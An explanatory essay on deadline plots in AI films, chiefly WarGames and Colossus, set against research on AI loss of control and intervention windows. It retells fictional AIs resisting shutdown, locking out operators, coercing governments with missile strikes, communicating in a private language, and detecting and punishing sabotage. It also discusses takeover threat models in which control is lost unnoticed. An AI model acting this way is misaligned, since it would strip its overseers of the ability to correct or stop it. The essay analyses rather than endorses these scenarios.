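# Ticking-clock plots in AI films and the assumption that humans will have time to intervene

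## What a ticking-clock plot assumes

In the last act of *WarGames*, a 1983 American thriller, a military supercomputer works through possible launch codes for the US nuclear arsenal while officers in a command centre try to stop it. They cannot log in to cancel the launch, and switching the machine off would launch the whole arsenal. A teenage hacker and the machine's designer set it to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it gives up the launch.

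In a ticking-clock plot, the characters must act before a stated time limit runs out. Many films about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) have one, though the device is much older than computers and also appears in romances and war films. It assumes that people will notice danger in time to do something about it, and some researchers doubt that this holds for AI. A 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, discusses "loss of control", in which AI models break out of their authorised limits and their operators can no longer prevent or contain the results. IST expects nothing like the Hollywood version, with an overnight takeover, a blackout and "blinking red lights".

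### How common deadlines are

*The Classical Hollywood Cinema* (1985) gives a rough idea of how often the device appears. To describe the typical American studio film, Bordwell, Staiger and Thompson used random numbers to pick 100 of the at least 15,000 features that American companies produced between 1915 and 1960. They studied each film on a viewing machine, took notes on every shot and summarised every scene. At least four-fifths of the films were fairly obscure, and over three-quarters contained one or more clearly stated deadlines.

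Bordwell, Staiger and Thompson (2010) pointed out in *The Classical Hollywood Cinema Twenty-Five Years Along* that the sample behind that number was not strictly random, since some films on their initial list had not survived. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way, so "most films" is about as precise as the claim should be. And a film counted if it had a single deadline anywhere. In *Miss Lulu Bett* (1921), the recurring deadline is the family's dinner hour. The finding therefore shows how readily Hollywood writers used time limits, not that three-quarters of their films were races against the clock from beginning to end.

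In his chapter on time, Bordwell separates deadlines by how much of the film they govern. The mildest and most common form is the appointment. When a man asks a woman to dinner, the audience expects to see the dinner, though perhaps nothing terrible happens if the couple miss it. A true deadline limits how long the characters have. The audience has to learn that limit, whether through a line of dialogue, a shot of a clock, or cutting back and forth between two lines of action.

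Most true deadlines are local, meaning they structure only one scene or a few. In *High Time* (1960), for example, college freshmen have to build a bonfire by seven o'clock. Local deadlines are most common at the climax. In *The Canterville Ghost* (1944), a ghost and a young man prove their courage by towing a ticking bomb while the ghost counts off the last twenty seconds. Other deadlines drive the plot of a whole film, as in *Roaring Timber* (1937), whose hero agrees to deliver eighty million feet of lumber in sixty days.

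The sample stops at 1960, and the evidence for later films is Bordwell's judgement as a historian, not a second count. In *Anatomy of the Action Picture*, Bordwell (2007) lists deadlines among five principles that he and Thompson consider crucial to most Hollywood films. He reports that screenwriters call the device the "ticking clock" and treat it as "virtually mandatory" at the climax. His case study is *Mission: Impossible III* (2006), in which the villain gives the agent Ethan Hunt 48 hours to find a mysterious object in exchange for his wife's life. Hunt's team has two hours when it goes after the object in Shanghai. At the climax, Hunt has an explosive capsule in his skull and perhaps four minutes.

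Not every film tradition relies on deadlines. In Michelangelo Antonioni's *L'avventura* (1960), a woman disappears on an island, her friends search for her, and the film never explains where she went. Bordwell jokes that in a Hollywood version, somebody would be sure to announce that her food will run out in three days. The disappearance would be the same, but the deadline would set a definite moment by which the searchers have succeeded or failed.

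### Four things the characters get

The wartime drama *Uncertain Glory* (1944), one of the hundred films in the sample, clearly shows all the parts of a ticking-clock plot without the distraction of computers. In Nazi-occupied France, the Gestapo will shoot one hundred hostages unless a saboteur gives himself up within five days. Bonet, a police detective, has just recaptured an escaped convict named Jean and tries to persuade him to pose as the saboteur. Jean falls in love and tries several times to escape. At five o'clock on the last day, he asks whether the deadline is six, then turns himself in.

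A ticking-clock plot first assumes a warning that the characters believe. In this case, the people who mean to carry out the threat make it openly, so nobody has to infer the danger from scattered clues. If the characters dismissed the warning, they would have no reason to hurry, even if it were accurate.

The characters also have a clock they can read. Bonet can plan around five days, and Jean can check whether it is six o'clock. The clock does not have to be a number. In *Fire Down Below* (1957), a man is trapped in the hold of a burning, sinking ship, and anyone looking at the fire and the water can tell that time is running out.

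An alarm and a clock do much to make a crisis legible, meaning that the people who must act can recognise the danger, agree on it and roughly understand it while it is happening. But they are not enough, because people can know that something is coming, and when, and still disagree about what it is.

A ticking-clock plot also assumes a decisive action, a single step that would end the threat if someone took it in time and leave nothing to be done afterwards. One man saves the hostages by walking into a Gestapo office. Cancelling a missile launch or shutting down a machine is also decisive. Many real dangers have no such step. A city that wants to survive its next flood needs years of building work by people who may not agree about who should pay for it.

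The fourth assumption is that the characters have enough time. It is the easiest to overlook because no prop or line of dialogue establishes it. Characters announce the alarm, point at the clock and explain what has to happen, but the audience learns that there was enough time only when the hero makes it. Jean needs only to reach the authorities and has an hour to do so, but the film could as easily have had him change his mind too late, at five past six.

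Screenwriters do let the clock run out, but they choose carefully where in the story it happens. Early in *Mission: Impossible III*, Hunt tries to save a young agent who has a capsule in her head like the one he will later carry. He plans to stop her heart and revive her, but he runs out of time and she dies, about 25 minutes into the film. At the climax his wife, a doctor, tries the same thing on him and it works. The agent's death persuades the audience that the clock is real, and it does little harm to the story because an hour and a half remains.

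The length of the film also reassures the audience. *Summary—“Time”*, a film-studies handout from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, says that viewers know the story will resolve itself just when it is time to go home, which leaves film-makers free to play with deadlines and digressions. The resolution may not be a rescue, but the danger, the attempt to stop it and the outcome will all fit into one evening, and nothing guarantees that in real life.

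### The window for intervention

Whether there is "enough time" comes down to two dates and a duration, and it helps to define them exactly.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent or substantially reduce the harm, whether or not the harm is visible yet. Recognition is the moment when the people who must act see the danger for what it is. The time between them is the window for intervention:

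window for intervention = time of the point of no return − time of recognition

Against this stands the response time, which is how long people need, once they have recognised the danger, to decide on an effective action and carry it out. The window is useful only if

window for intervention > response time.

Suppose people recognise a danger on day 10, their response takes 3 days, and the point of no return is day 14. They have a 4-day window, so if they start at once, they finish with one day to spare. They must start by day 11, but nothing in particular happens that day to alert them, and a single day spent arguing over whether the alarm is genuine uses up the whole margin.

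If the dates stay the same but the response takes 5 days, people finish on day 15, a day late. They saw the danger before the point of no return, but the 4-day window was too short for the response.

If the point of no return was day 8 and nobody looked until day 10, the time left to intervene was minus 2 days. The harm itself might not arrive until day 30, so people on day 10 could easily mistake the almost three quiet weeks ahead for time to intervene. A film with a countdown to an explosion hides this possibility because somebody can still cut the wire until the last few seconds, so the point of no return and the harm come at practically the same moment.

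The point of no return depends on what people are able to do. A town with ten fire engines can let a fire burn longer than a town with one and still save the street. The point of no return can also differ from one harm to another. It may be too late to save the house well before it is too late to save the people inside.

Climate scientists have published a test very close to this one. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, wanted to say what makes a situation an emergency, and defined emergency as risk multiplied by urgency. Risk is the probability of a bad outcome, *p*, times the damage it would do, *D*. Urgency is the reaction time to an alert, τ, divided by the intervention time left, *T*. So

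E = p × D × τ / T,

and when τ / T is greater than 1, "we have lost control". In the example above, a 3-day response in a 4-day window gives 0.75, and a 5-day response gives 1.25. The fraction has the advantage of showing urgency rise smoothly as time runs down. It behaves badly once the point of no return lies in the past, since a window of minus 2 days would give minus 1.5, which is less than 1 and would look perfectly safe. For that case subtraction is the better tool.

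Lenton and colleagues then put estimates into the fraction. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing more or less by itself. They argued that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years, so people might already have lost control of whether tipping happens. But they held that people could still affect how fast the damage builds up. They estimated that sea-level rise of around 10 metres could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2 °C. It may therefore be too late to prevent the melting but still possible to slow it by thousands of years, which is why the definition of the point of no return has to include the words "or substantially reduce".

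### Three claims against the plot

People who think the films mislead about AI often object that there will be no warning. This objection conflates three claims about different parts of the formula, and a person can hold any one without the others.

One claim is that the signs of danger may be unclear. Everyone could see the evidence but disagree about what it means, or wait for others to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, made this the theme of his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In terms of the formula, recognition comes late because there is no alarm that people believe, as there is in the plot.

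A separate claim is that the deadline may be unknown, even when people completely agree that the danger is real. Seismologists agree that certain faults will produce large earthquakes, but they cannot name the year. With AI, the uncertainty is about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, and Yudkowsky holds that important technologies have very often seemed decades away five years before they appeared. People then have to choose how fast to act without knowing how much time they have to intervene.

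The point of no return may also pass unnoticed. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the day people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk from AI, which could be years before any AI visibly runs anything. IST describes a slower version, in which people lose control so gradually that they notice only when it is too late.

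All three claims contain the word "may", so they are much weaker than a prediction that no warning will come. They could hold even if some AI dangers are obvious, and one unclear danger is not enough to establish them for AI in general. If the signs are unclear or the date is unknown, being able to act in one day instead of three helps, because more of the possible windows are long enough. It doesn't help if the point of no return was day 8 and it is now day 10.

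## Why suspense favours a visible deadline

A danger with unclear signs or an unknown date is of little use to a director who wants suspense. Alfred Hitchcock liked to explain why with a bomb. In the version he gave the French director François Truffaut, two people are chatting at a table when a bomb underneath it explodes. The audience gets fifteen seconds of surprise after a dull scene. In his second scenario, the audience has seen an anarchist plant the bomb and knows it will go off at one o'clock, and a clock on the set shows a quarter to one. The same chat now holds their attention for fifteen minutes because they long to warn the people at the table.

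The preference for suspense over surprise is much older than Hitchcock. Bordwell (2013), in *Hitchcock, Lessing, and the bomb under the table*, found it in notes the German playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote between 1767 and 1769. "Whoever is struck down in a moment, I can only pity for a moment," Lessing wrote, and he thought that for every event a playwright should hide from the audience, there were ten or more the audience should see coming. By the time Hitchcock started making films, this was more or less a given in playwriting manuals. Hitchcock did not always follow it. *Psycho* depends on surprise, and he made an exception for stories whose main attraction is a twist ending.

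*It doesn't pay to antagonize the public* (2000) quotes another version of the bomb story, in which one of the men finally suggests leaving and another wants to finish his coffee first. The coffee matters only because there is a bomb and a clock. Every minute the men stay in their seats makes their deaths a little more likely, so the audience learns something even while the men do nothing.

### A budget of suspense

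Three economists, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, turned the idea into a formula. They wanted to explain why people seek out information they cannot use, such as the progress of a tennis match. Let μ(t) be the probability that the audience gives to a disaster at time t. Then

suspense at time t = E[(μ(t+1) − μ(t))²],

where E means the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by how likely each thing is. Surprise is the change that then occurs, from μ(t) to μ(t+1). A viewer feels suspense before the news and surprise after it.

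Suppose the audience of a ten-scene film starts out giving disaster a 50% chance and knows the outcome by the end. If nine scenes reveal nothing and one reveals everything, the probability jumps from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 in that one scene. Either way it moves by 0.5, and the square of 0.5 is 0.25.

Suppose the film splits the news between two scenes. The first moves the audience's estimate of the chance of disaster from 50% to either 25% or 75%, a change of 0.25, which is 0.0625 when squared. From 75%, the second scene either confirms the disaster (a change of 0.25, with probability 0.75) or averts it (a change of 0.75, with probability 0.25). The expected squared change is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, and it is the same from 25%. The total for the film is again 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25.

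The total is always 0.25, however the writer tells the story. Viewers who reason correctly cannot expect their opinion to drift in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed it. This makes the changes at different times uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole change, which is p(1 − p) for a starting probability p. Ely and colleagues call this a "budget of variance". They add up the squared changes for both outcomes, disaster and rescue, so their figure for even odds is 0.5, but this doesn't affect the comparisons. Once a writer has set the odds, they can choose only how to distribute the variance over the story.

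Ely and colleagues assume that suspense has diminishing returns, so in their model an audience enjoys a gradual revelation more than a sudden one. In the main version, the audience's enjoyment of a scene is the square root of the expected squared change in its beliefs. A single revelation then yields √0.25 = 0.5, while ten equal steps yield 10 × √0.025, or about 1.58, more than three times as much for the same danger at the same odds. The factor of three depends on the square root, but any function with diminishing returns would favour the gradual film, so to that extent the result follows from the assumption. Ely and colleagues defend the assumption by imagining two mystery novels, one with clues in every chapter and one that names the murderer in a single chapter, with nothing happening before or after. They think a reader looking for suspense would obviously choose the first.

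A plot with ten equal steps looks a lot like a thriller. After the opening scene, the audience puts the chance of disaster at about 66% or 34%. Most later scenes move that estimate a little further in the same direction, but occasionally a twist moves it to the other side of 50%. The twists become rarer and larger. The chance of one is about 15% in the second scene and less than 3% in the last, when an audience that was 97% sure of disaster could learn that it has been avoided.

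A disaster without warning creates little suspense because all the news comes at once and the audience had little reason to expect it. If viewers initially give the disaster a 1% chance, the budget is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and a single revelation yields suspense of about 0.1. The disaster itself is an enormous surprise, but it happens only once. The model doesn't cover a danger the audience has never thought of. Ely and colleagues avoid that case by imagining a mystery writer whose murderer is always one of the characters introduced at the start.

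The formula itself favours gradual news, not a deadline. A detective can collect clues for months without one. When Ely and colleagues added a penalty for taking up the audience's time, they found that a writer could not gain any real suspense by making the ending time uncertain, but some stories with an uncertain ending time did just as well as those with a fixed one.

Films use a visible clock for more practical reasons. It makes idle minutes informative, as with the coffee, and it gives the film a reason to end when it does, so viewers don't wonder why the matter has to be settled tonight. As Bordwell and colleagues put it, the length of the action then seems to come from the story and not from the narrator.

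### What the experiments found

Measuring μ(t) for somebody watching a film is hard, so Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), in *The critical moment is coming*, tested the formula with a card game similar to blackjack. They recruited 263 people online. Players drew from a deck of nine cards, which they could see in advance, and lost if their total went too high. Some cards had negative values, so a total could also fall. On each turn a player saw two cards, rated the suspense from 1 to 5, and then spun a wheel to decide which one counted.

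Li and colleagues rigged the wheel, fixing every sequence beforehand so that they could show the same cards to people playing by different rules. One group lost as soon as their total went above 7. For the other group, only the final total mattered, and it had to be no higher than 3. The same draw could therefore be critical for one group and harmless for the other. Since both groups saw the same cards, the difference in suspense had to come from what the players expected.

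The difference between the two groups' ratings closely followed the formula's predictions from turn to turn, with a correlation of 0.80. Each player also played one control game in which the draws did not affect the chance of winning. In the two versions of that game, players gave the lowest possible rating 72% and 53% of the time.

The correlation probably overstates the formula's accuracy a little. Li and colleagues had used a computer search to find sequences for which the formula predicted very different suspense under the two rules, so the test shows that the formula gets large contrasts right. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, later used a wider range of games and reported that the formula still explained the ratings, while most of the simpler rules they compared it with did not.

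The 2019 experiment compared the formula with six alternatives. Three also measured how much a player's belief was about to change, but used something other than the square. The others were the player's current uncertainty, the probability of losing, and how close the next card could bring the total to the limit. The best fit was the expected absolute change, which is the expected size of the change without squaring. It best described 131 of the 263 players, while the squared version best described only 7. Current uncertainty was best for 52 and closeness to the limit for 40, so quite a few players may not have been looking ahead in the way the theory requires.

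Gradual disasters still score higher than sudden ones when the measure is absolute change in probability. A single revelation from even odds gives an average change of 0.5. Moving first to 25% or 75% and then to certainty gives an average total of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. This result doesn't assume diminishing returns, so the argument is stronger than in its original form.

People also seem to act on suspense, not just report it. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of television audiences for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching.

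A much older experiment fits the formula less well. Comisky and Bryant (1982) made versions of a chase sequence that varied the hero's apparent chance of survival (none, 1 in 100, 25 in 100, 50 in 100 or certain) and how much reason the audience had to like him. Viewers felt more suspense when they liked the hero more. Suspense was lowest when the outcome seemed certain either way, as the formula predicts, but highest when the hero's chance was about 1 in 100. When one remaining scene will settle the outcome, the formula predicts the most suspense at even odds and only about a fifth as much at 1 in 100.

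The formula predicts equal suspense from a 1% chance of survival and a 1% chance of death, but viewers evidently respond to them differently. Comisky and Bryant had no condition between a 50% and a 100% chance of survival, so their experiment cannot show how little suspense a nearly safe hero would create. But Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their control games. The formula predicted no suspense in either version, yet players reported more in the one where they were close to the limit and went on to lose.

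Screenwriters have a reason to make the hero's chances look dreadful just before the end, and a running clock makes them look worse with every wasted minute. A hero who needs three minutes and has three days is not in much danger, so the film needs a window for intervention that is barely longer than the time the hero needs, and preferably one that looks shorter.

### Who gets the warning

In Hitchcock's example, the audience learns about the bomb fifteen minutes before it explodes, but the men in the scene learn of it only when it goes off, so they have no time to intervene. The scene is still suspenseful. Suspense can therefore explain why a film gives the audience a warning and a deadline, but not why it gives the characters both as well.

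Hitchcock had filmed something very like this in *Sabotage* (1936). A saboteur gives a bomb to his wife's young brother, Stevie, who doesn't know what he is carrying, and sends him across London. He has strict orders to arrive by 1:30, which, according to the home-video label Criterion, is fifteen minutes before the explosion. A salesman and the Lord Mayor's parade delay him, and the bomb explodes on a bus, killing him.

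Audiences hated the explosion, and Hitchcock came to agree with them. "The bomb should never have gone off," he said in an interview on MoMA's website, because viewers need relief after so much tension. Chicago Film Society's *Burned Out* quotes him as saying that he broke the rule that the hero is always rescued at the last minute, though the society thinks the film works because it is so ruthless.

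The scene followed the formula, since the audience knew about the bomb, knew the time and had every reason to worry. Ely and colleagues allow for viewers who want a particular ending, but they count getting it as a separate benefit that does not change the best way to reveal information. The protests over *Sabotage* therefore suggest that viewers wanted a rescue as well as suspense.

The rescue rule raises a problem for the formula. In the model, if readers think there is a 90% chance that the butler did it, he has to be guilty in 90% of such books. People who have seen many thrillers know that the hero usually survives, so they should think disaster unlikely and feel little suspense, yet they still find thrillers suspenseful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* describes a harder case, in which fans find an action film suspenseful even though they have already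 seen it and know how it ends.

Viewers may respond to the odds inside the story and set aside what they know about films. If so, the odds at the climax don't predict how the film will end. Heroes whose chances look like 1 in 100 win in film after film, and a viewer who took those odds literally would overestimate how often long shots succeed.

Even a taste for rescue can be satisfied without giving anyone time to act. Stevie's bomb, for example, could have been a dud. A ticking-clock plot also needs the convention that protagonists affect the outcome. In the classical Hollywood film, as Bordwell and colleagues describe it, characters and their actions hold the chain of cause and effect together. A bomb that spares everyone by luck would break that chain, and so would one that kills everyone before they have heard of it. The convention therefore creates a window for intervention, because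 someone in the story has to find out early enough to act.

Other traditions do without a visible deadline. Lessing admired Euripides for letting spectators foresee the misfortunes of his characters, and Bordwell notes that Greek tragedy creates a kind of suspense even though the audience expects an inevitable catastrophe. Like Antonioni, the European art-film directors Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman often refused deadlines. Bordwell and colleagues observe that chance encounters replace appointments in such films, and that the audience cannot tell when the chain of events will be complete because the endings are open. The Japanese director Yasujirō Ozu built films around the repeated routines of family life. The French comic director Jacques Tati might set a film over a week, but nothing has to happen by the end of it.

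The deadline is thus a convention of one very successful kind of film, and stories can work without it. A director working in Antonioni's style could make a film about an AI disaster in which nobody ever learns when the disaster became unavoidable, though it would probably sell fewer tickets than *Mission: Impossible*.

### What the films are evidence of

If film-makers choose stories for their suspense and for heroes who can affect the outcome, their films are not a fair sample of the ways a disaster could happen. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He wrote that such an ending might be much more probable than one in which heroes beat off an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He supposed that people judge how realistic a future is partly by how familiar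 it seems from films and novels. They would then overrate the futures that make good stories, a mistake he called "good-story bias".

Some invented numbers show how far the argument goes. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a real AI crisis would leave people time to act, and then watches a thriller in which the characters have time. Suppose also that 90% of such thrillers would give their characters time whatever the truth about AI, since the writers need it for the plot. By Bayes' rule, the viewer's new estimate should be

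(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.4,

exactly what it was before. If writers pay some attention to experts, the film might carry a little information. Say that only 80% of thrillers would give the characters time in a world where real crises did not. The estimate then rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.48), or about 43%. One film would still be very weak evidence, and a hundred films by writers who copy one another would not be a hundred times better.

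But nothing in this calculation brings the estimate below 40%. Selection is a reason to ignore the films and return to whatever the other evidence supports. The Hollywood convention that there is time to act is not evidence that there will be none, just as detective novels that reveal the murderer, as nearly all do because readers want to know who did it, are not evidence that real police never solve a murder.

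Bostrom also suggested that people who suspect good-story bias should raise their credence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. That is good advice for people whose estimates the films have already distorted. If thrillers have raised a viewer's estimate from 40% to 60%, the viewer should go back to 40%, but somebody who never took the films seriously has nothing to correct.

It is also unclear whether scenarios too dull for a thriller would give people more or less time to intervene than films do. Extinction without warning makes a poor thriller, but so does a danger that people have thirty years to deal with, or a fault that an engineer notices and fixes the next day.

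## The countdowns in WarGames and Colossus

*WarGames* has three countdowns, each shorter than the one before, and the characters win at the last moment. In the 1970 American science-fiction thriller *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the characters lose after planning on having three years.

### From 28 hours to six minutes

*WarGames* opens with a drill that the participants cannot tell from a real war. Two officers in an underground missile centre receive an order to launch, and the senior one takes his hand off the key even though his junior is pointing a gun at him. As Mandel recounts in *Is this a game, or is it real?* (2021), crews elsewhere fail the same test, and computer specialist John McKittrick proposes taking people "out of the loop". NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, hands the launch controls to a computer called WOPR, which runs simulated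 wars all day to find ways to improve its score.

David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, is searching by phone for a computer game company when he reaches WOPR instead. He guesses the password, "Joshua", the name of the designer's dead son. He then picks "Global Thermonuclear War" and plays the Soviet side. On NORAD's screens, the simulation looks like a real attack. David breaks the connection, but WOPR carries on because it doesn't distinguish between a game and a war.

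The US military grades its readiness for war on a scale called DEFCON, from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent. As WOPR feeds NORAD false reports of Soviet bombers and submarines, the officers move down the scale. On its own, the scale is a poor clock because each level shows how serious the alert is but not how long it will last. An alert can also continue after its cause is gone. NORAD is still at DEFCON 4 after David has confessed. An answer on Movie Mistakes' *WarGames (1983)*, a page where viewers collect the film's errors, explains that the Americans are waiting for the Soviets to stand down first.

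In *WarGames*, David learns the deadline when he asks WOPR whether it is still playing. It replies that it should reach DEFCON 1 and release its missiles in 28 hours. David believes the warning, but the FBI has arrested him, and McKittrick thinks he is working for the Soviets. The officers who could intervene also believe they are in danger, but from the Soviets rather than from WOPR.

David spends much of the 28 hours getting NORAD's officers to recognise the right countdown. He slips out of NORAD with a group of tourists and travels to an island off Oregon, where WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, lives under another name. Falken thinks nuclear war is inevitable and has to be persuaded to return. A contributor to Movie Mistakes wonders why none of the officers noticed the "game time remaining" on their screens. The film's last act depends on their missing it, since noticing it might have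 given NORAD a day or more to deal with WOPR.

By the time Falken arrives, the screens show hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for American targets. The officers know roughly when the first should land, and their commander, General Beringer, has to decide whether to fire back before then. Falken and the teenagers persuade him to wait. The moment of impact passes, and the three bases that should have been hit first report that they are unharmed. Holding fire is the right decision, and the officers learn that the attack is false by letting the countdown run out.

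WOPR still has a game to finish, so it starts searching for the launch code on its own. A plot summary called *WarGames* puts the time it needs at six minutes and adds that WOPR locks everyone out of the system. By then the danger is real, and everyone present agrees on what it is with six minutes left.

### Why nobody can unplug it

Beringer suggests unplugging the machine, as many viewers probably would. Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023), a computer-science blog post, quotes the reply: "It would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD." The computers in the missile silos would then carry out their last instructions and launch.

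Engineers call such a system fail-deadly. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want its missiles to launch even if nobody is left to give the order. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could launch a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. But Perimeter still relied on a few people in a deep bunker to start the process, whereas in *WarGames* McKittrick has removed the people.

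The blogger would have unplugged the computers in the silos instead, "but that wouldn't have kept the movie going". A reader replied that the film deals with a similar idea when somebody asks about disarming the missiles and learns that there are over a thousand and no time. The same reader had a better solution, which was for the officers to move to DEFCON 2, because WOPR's system accepts a launch code only at DEFCON 1. Movie Mistakes also lists this as a plot hole.

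The screenwriters needed to rule out every way to intervene except one, but they left a second one open. The oversight is understandable, because a real system complicated enough to launch a thousand missiles would probably have many points where someone could interfere, some of them slow or unreliable. A ticking-clock plot has to reduce these to a single decisive action, preferably one the audience can follow.

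In *WarGames*, the humans intervene with a children's game. Falken has already compared nuclear war to tic-tac-toe, in which two experienced players always draw. He and David get WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and it draws repeatedly. WOPR then finds the launch code, but before using it, simulates all its plans for nuclear war. It finds no winner in any of them and concludes that the only winning move is not to play.

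So the clock does run out, because WOPR has the complete code before it gives up. By then the humans have already acted and can only watch. Their plan works because WOPR can apply what it learns from one game to another, and because its goal is to win, not to destroy anything. A machine that scored points for killing Russians would have drawn a different conclusion from tic-tac-toe.

The scene also depends on McKittrick having taken the officers out of the silos at the start of the film. If they were still there, WOPR could not have launched the missiles with the code alone, because two people would also have had to turn their keys. Some crews refused to launch in the drill, and NORAD no longer has that safeguard in the last six minutes.

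### A launch code in 360 tries

The code is CPE 1704 TKS. It has ten characters, each of which could be one of 26 letters or 10 digits, and on the screen they lock into place one at a time. IMDb points out in its list of goofs that this makes the search very easy. If WOPR can confirm each character separately, it needs at most

10 × 36 = 360 tries.

A well-designed lock gives no such help. Somebody who enters nine correct characters and one wrong one gets the same refusal as somebody who gets all ten wrong. WOPR would then have to find one combination among

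36¹⁰ ≈ 3.66 × 10¹⁵.

At a million tries a second, WOPR would need about 116 years to test every possible launch code, and would find the right one after 58 years on average. If WOPR tried only codes in the right format, with three letters, four digits and three more letters, there would be only about 3.1 trillion possibilities, and the search would take 18 days on average.

None of these figures fits a six-minute scene. At the same million tries a second, 360 tries take less than half a thousandth of a second, so the missiles would launch before Beringer could tell anyone to unplug WOPR. To spread 360 tries over six minutes, WOPR would have to slow down to one a second. To be sure of finding the whole code in six minutes without confirming any characters along the way, it would need about ten trillion tries a second.

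The way the code appears on the screen matters even more than the speed. If WOPR could only test the code whole, the officers would see one failure after another and then a launch, and they could not tell from the screen whether they had a minute left or a century. Statisticians use the term hazard rate for the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. At a million tries a second, WOPR's hazard rate for the next six minutes would be about 1 in 10 million on the first evening. After 58 years of failures, it would have risen only to 1 in 5 million, so the launch would still come without warning.

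In WarGames, the characters of the launch code lock one by one, so viewers can see when seven are in place and three are missing. The film-makers turned a search that would normally give no warning before it succeeded into a countdown. This isn't quite impossible, since badly designed password checks can reveal one character at a time, but if a military's launch codes had that flaw, fixing it would be more urgent than dealing with AI.

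Film-makers had good reason to invent visuals for computers. Mandel notes that early computers disappointed visitors because the machine that did all the work just sat there, so programmers wrote demonstration programs that put something on a screen. One of these, *Spacewar* (1962), was an ancestor of the arcade game. The *WarGames* crew spent seven months producing animations for NORAD's displays, and the finished set was more impressive than the real command centre.

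### Three years in Colossus

*Colossus* begins with Charles Forbin walking alone through the enormous computer he designed, inside a mountain, as the lights come on. He seals it behind metal doors and a chasm filled with radiation. The computer has its own nuclear reactor and complete control of the American nuclear arsenal. The essay *Colossus* (Reactor, 2026), by the novelist Kali Wallace, stresses that nobody can turn the machine off or interfere with it, and that its builders present this as an advantage.

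The President then tells the world, in a speech that *Overview — Colossus* (2019) transcribes, that Colossus has been responsible for the country's defence since three o'clock that morning. When the public first hears of the decision, it has already taken effect and nobody can reverse it.

Within minutes Colossus reports that there is another system. The other system is Guardian, a similar Soviet machine that the CIA had failed to identify. Forbin's team at first takes the message for a prank, and Forbin decides that Colossus must be better built than he thought. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The two machines start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then switch to a language no human can follow. The leaders cut the link because they are worried about their secrets.

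Both machines demand that the link be restored. According to *Overview — Colossus*, they threaten "ACTION", and when the humans ignore this, each launches a missile at the other's country. Here the film has a conventional ticking clock, because everyone knows about the missiles, roughly how long they will take, and that restoring the link would stop them. The Americans restore their side in time, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets also try, but a longer review on the same site, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, points out that they are too slow, and they lose an oil complex and a nearby town.

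Obeying the machines is the decisive action in this race. It saves Texas, but it also leaves the two machines connected and shows them that the threat works. The governments hide what happened, and the Soviets blame the town's destruction on a meteorite.

After that, the film has no deadline for a while. Forbin flies to Rome to meet Guardian's designer, Kuprin, and agents acting on the machines' orders shoot Kuprin in front of him. Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. Forbin persuades it to give him a few private hours a week with a colleague, Cleo Markham, by claiming that she is his mistress. They use the time to pass messages to the rest of the team.

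Their plan is sensible because Colossus, though out of reach, can only threaten people with missiles, which technicians have to maintain. As Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) retells it, the Americans and Soviets will secretly replace the triggers of all their warheads with dummies over three years. Then Colossus orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control. This gives the technicians an excuse to work on the missiles, so Forbin's team expects to finish much sooner and celebrates.

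Some of the programmers try a quicker method and feed Colossus a test program meant to overload it. Colossus detects the attempt and has them shot. It has also been watching the work on the warheads, which had seemed to go unnoticed. It reveals this in a worldwide broadcast and detonates two warheads in their silos, one in each country, while crews are working on them. It then plans a larger computer on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave.

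Forbin's side has nearly everything that the characters in *WarGames* lack. They understand the danger after the first missile exchange, and the Americans and Soviets agree on it. Their plan targets the source of the machine's power, and as far as they can tell, they have years to carry it out. Reactor notes that the two superpowers cooperate throughout the film, but too late.

Forbin's team loses because it could no longer stop the machine once Forbin had switched it on. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* describes the machine as uncontrollable from then on and calls it hard to believe that engineers would build it without a way to unplug it. The chance to intervene had therefore passed before anybody recognised the danger. The three years were only an estimate of how long the work would take, but Forbin's team mistook them for time in which the work could succeed.

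A viewer could argue that humans still had a chance to intervene shortly after activation. Colossus gets its cameras in the missile silos only after it has begun giving orders, so at first it may have been unable to see what technicians did to the warheads. To use that gap, they would have had to disarm a large part of both arsenals before the cameras arrived, without mentioning it in any message that Colossus could intercept. They estimated that the job would take three years, whereas before activation Forbin would only have needed to build in an off switch.

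People could no longer get back control afterwards, but they could still reduce some of the harm. If the Soviets had restored the link an hour earlier, the town would have survived. Most of the deaths in the film result from resistance, and the humans could have avoided many of them by giving in sooner.

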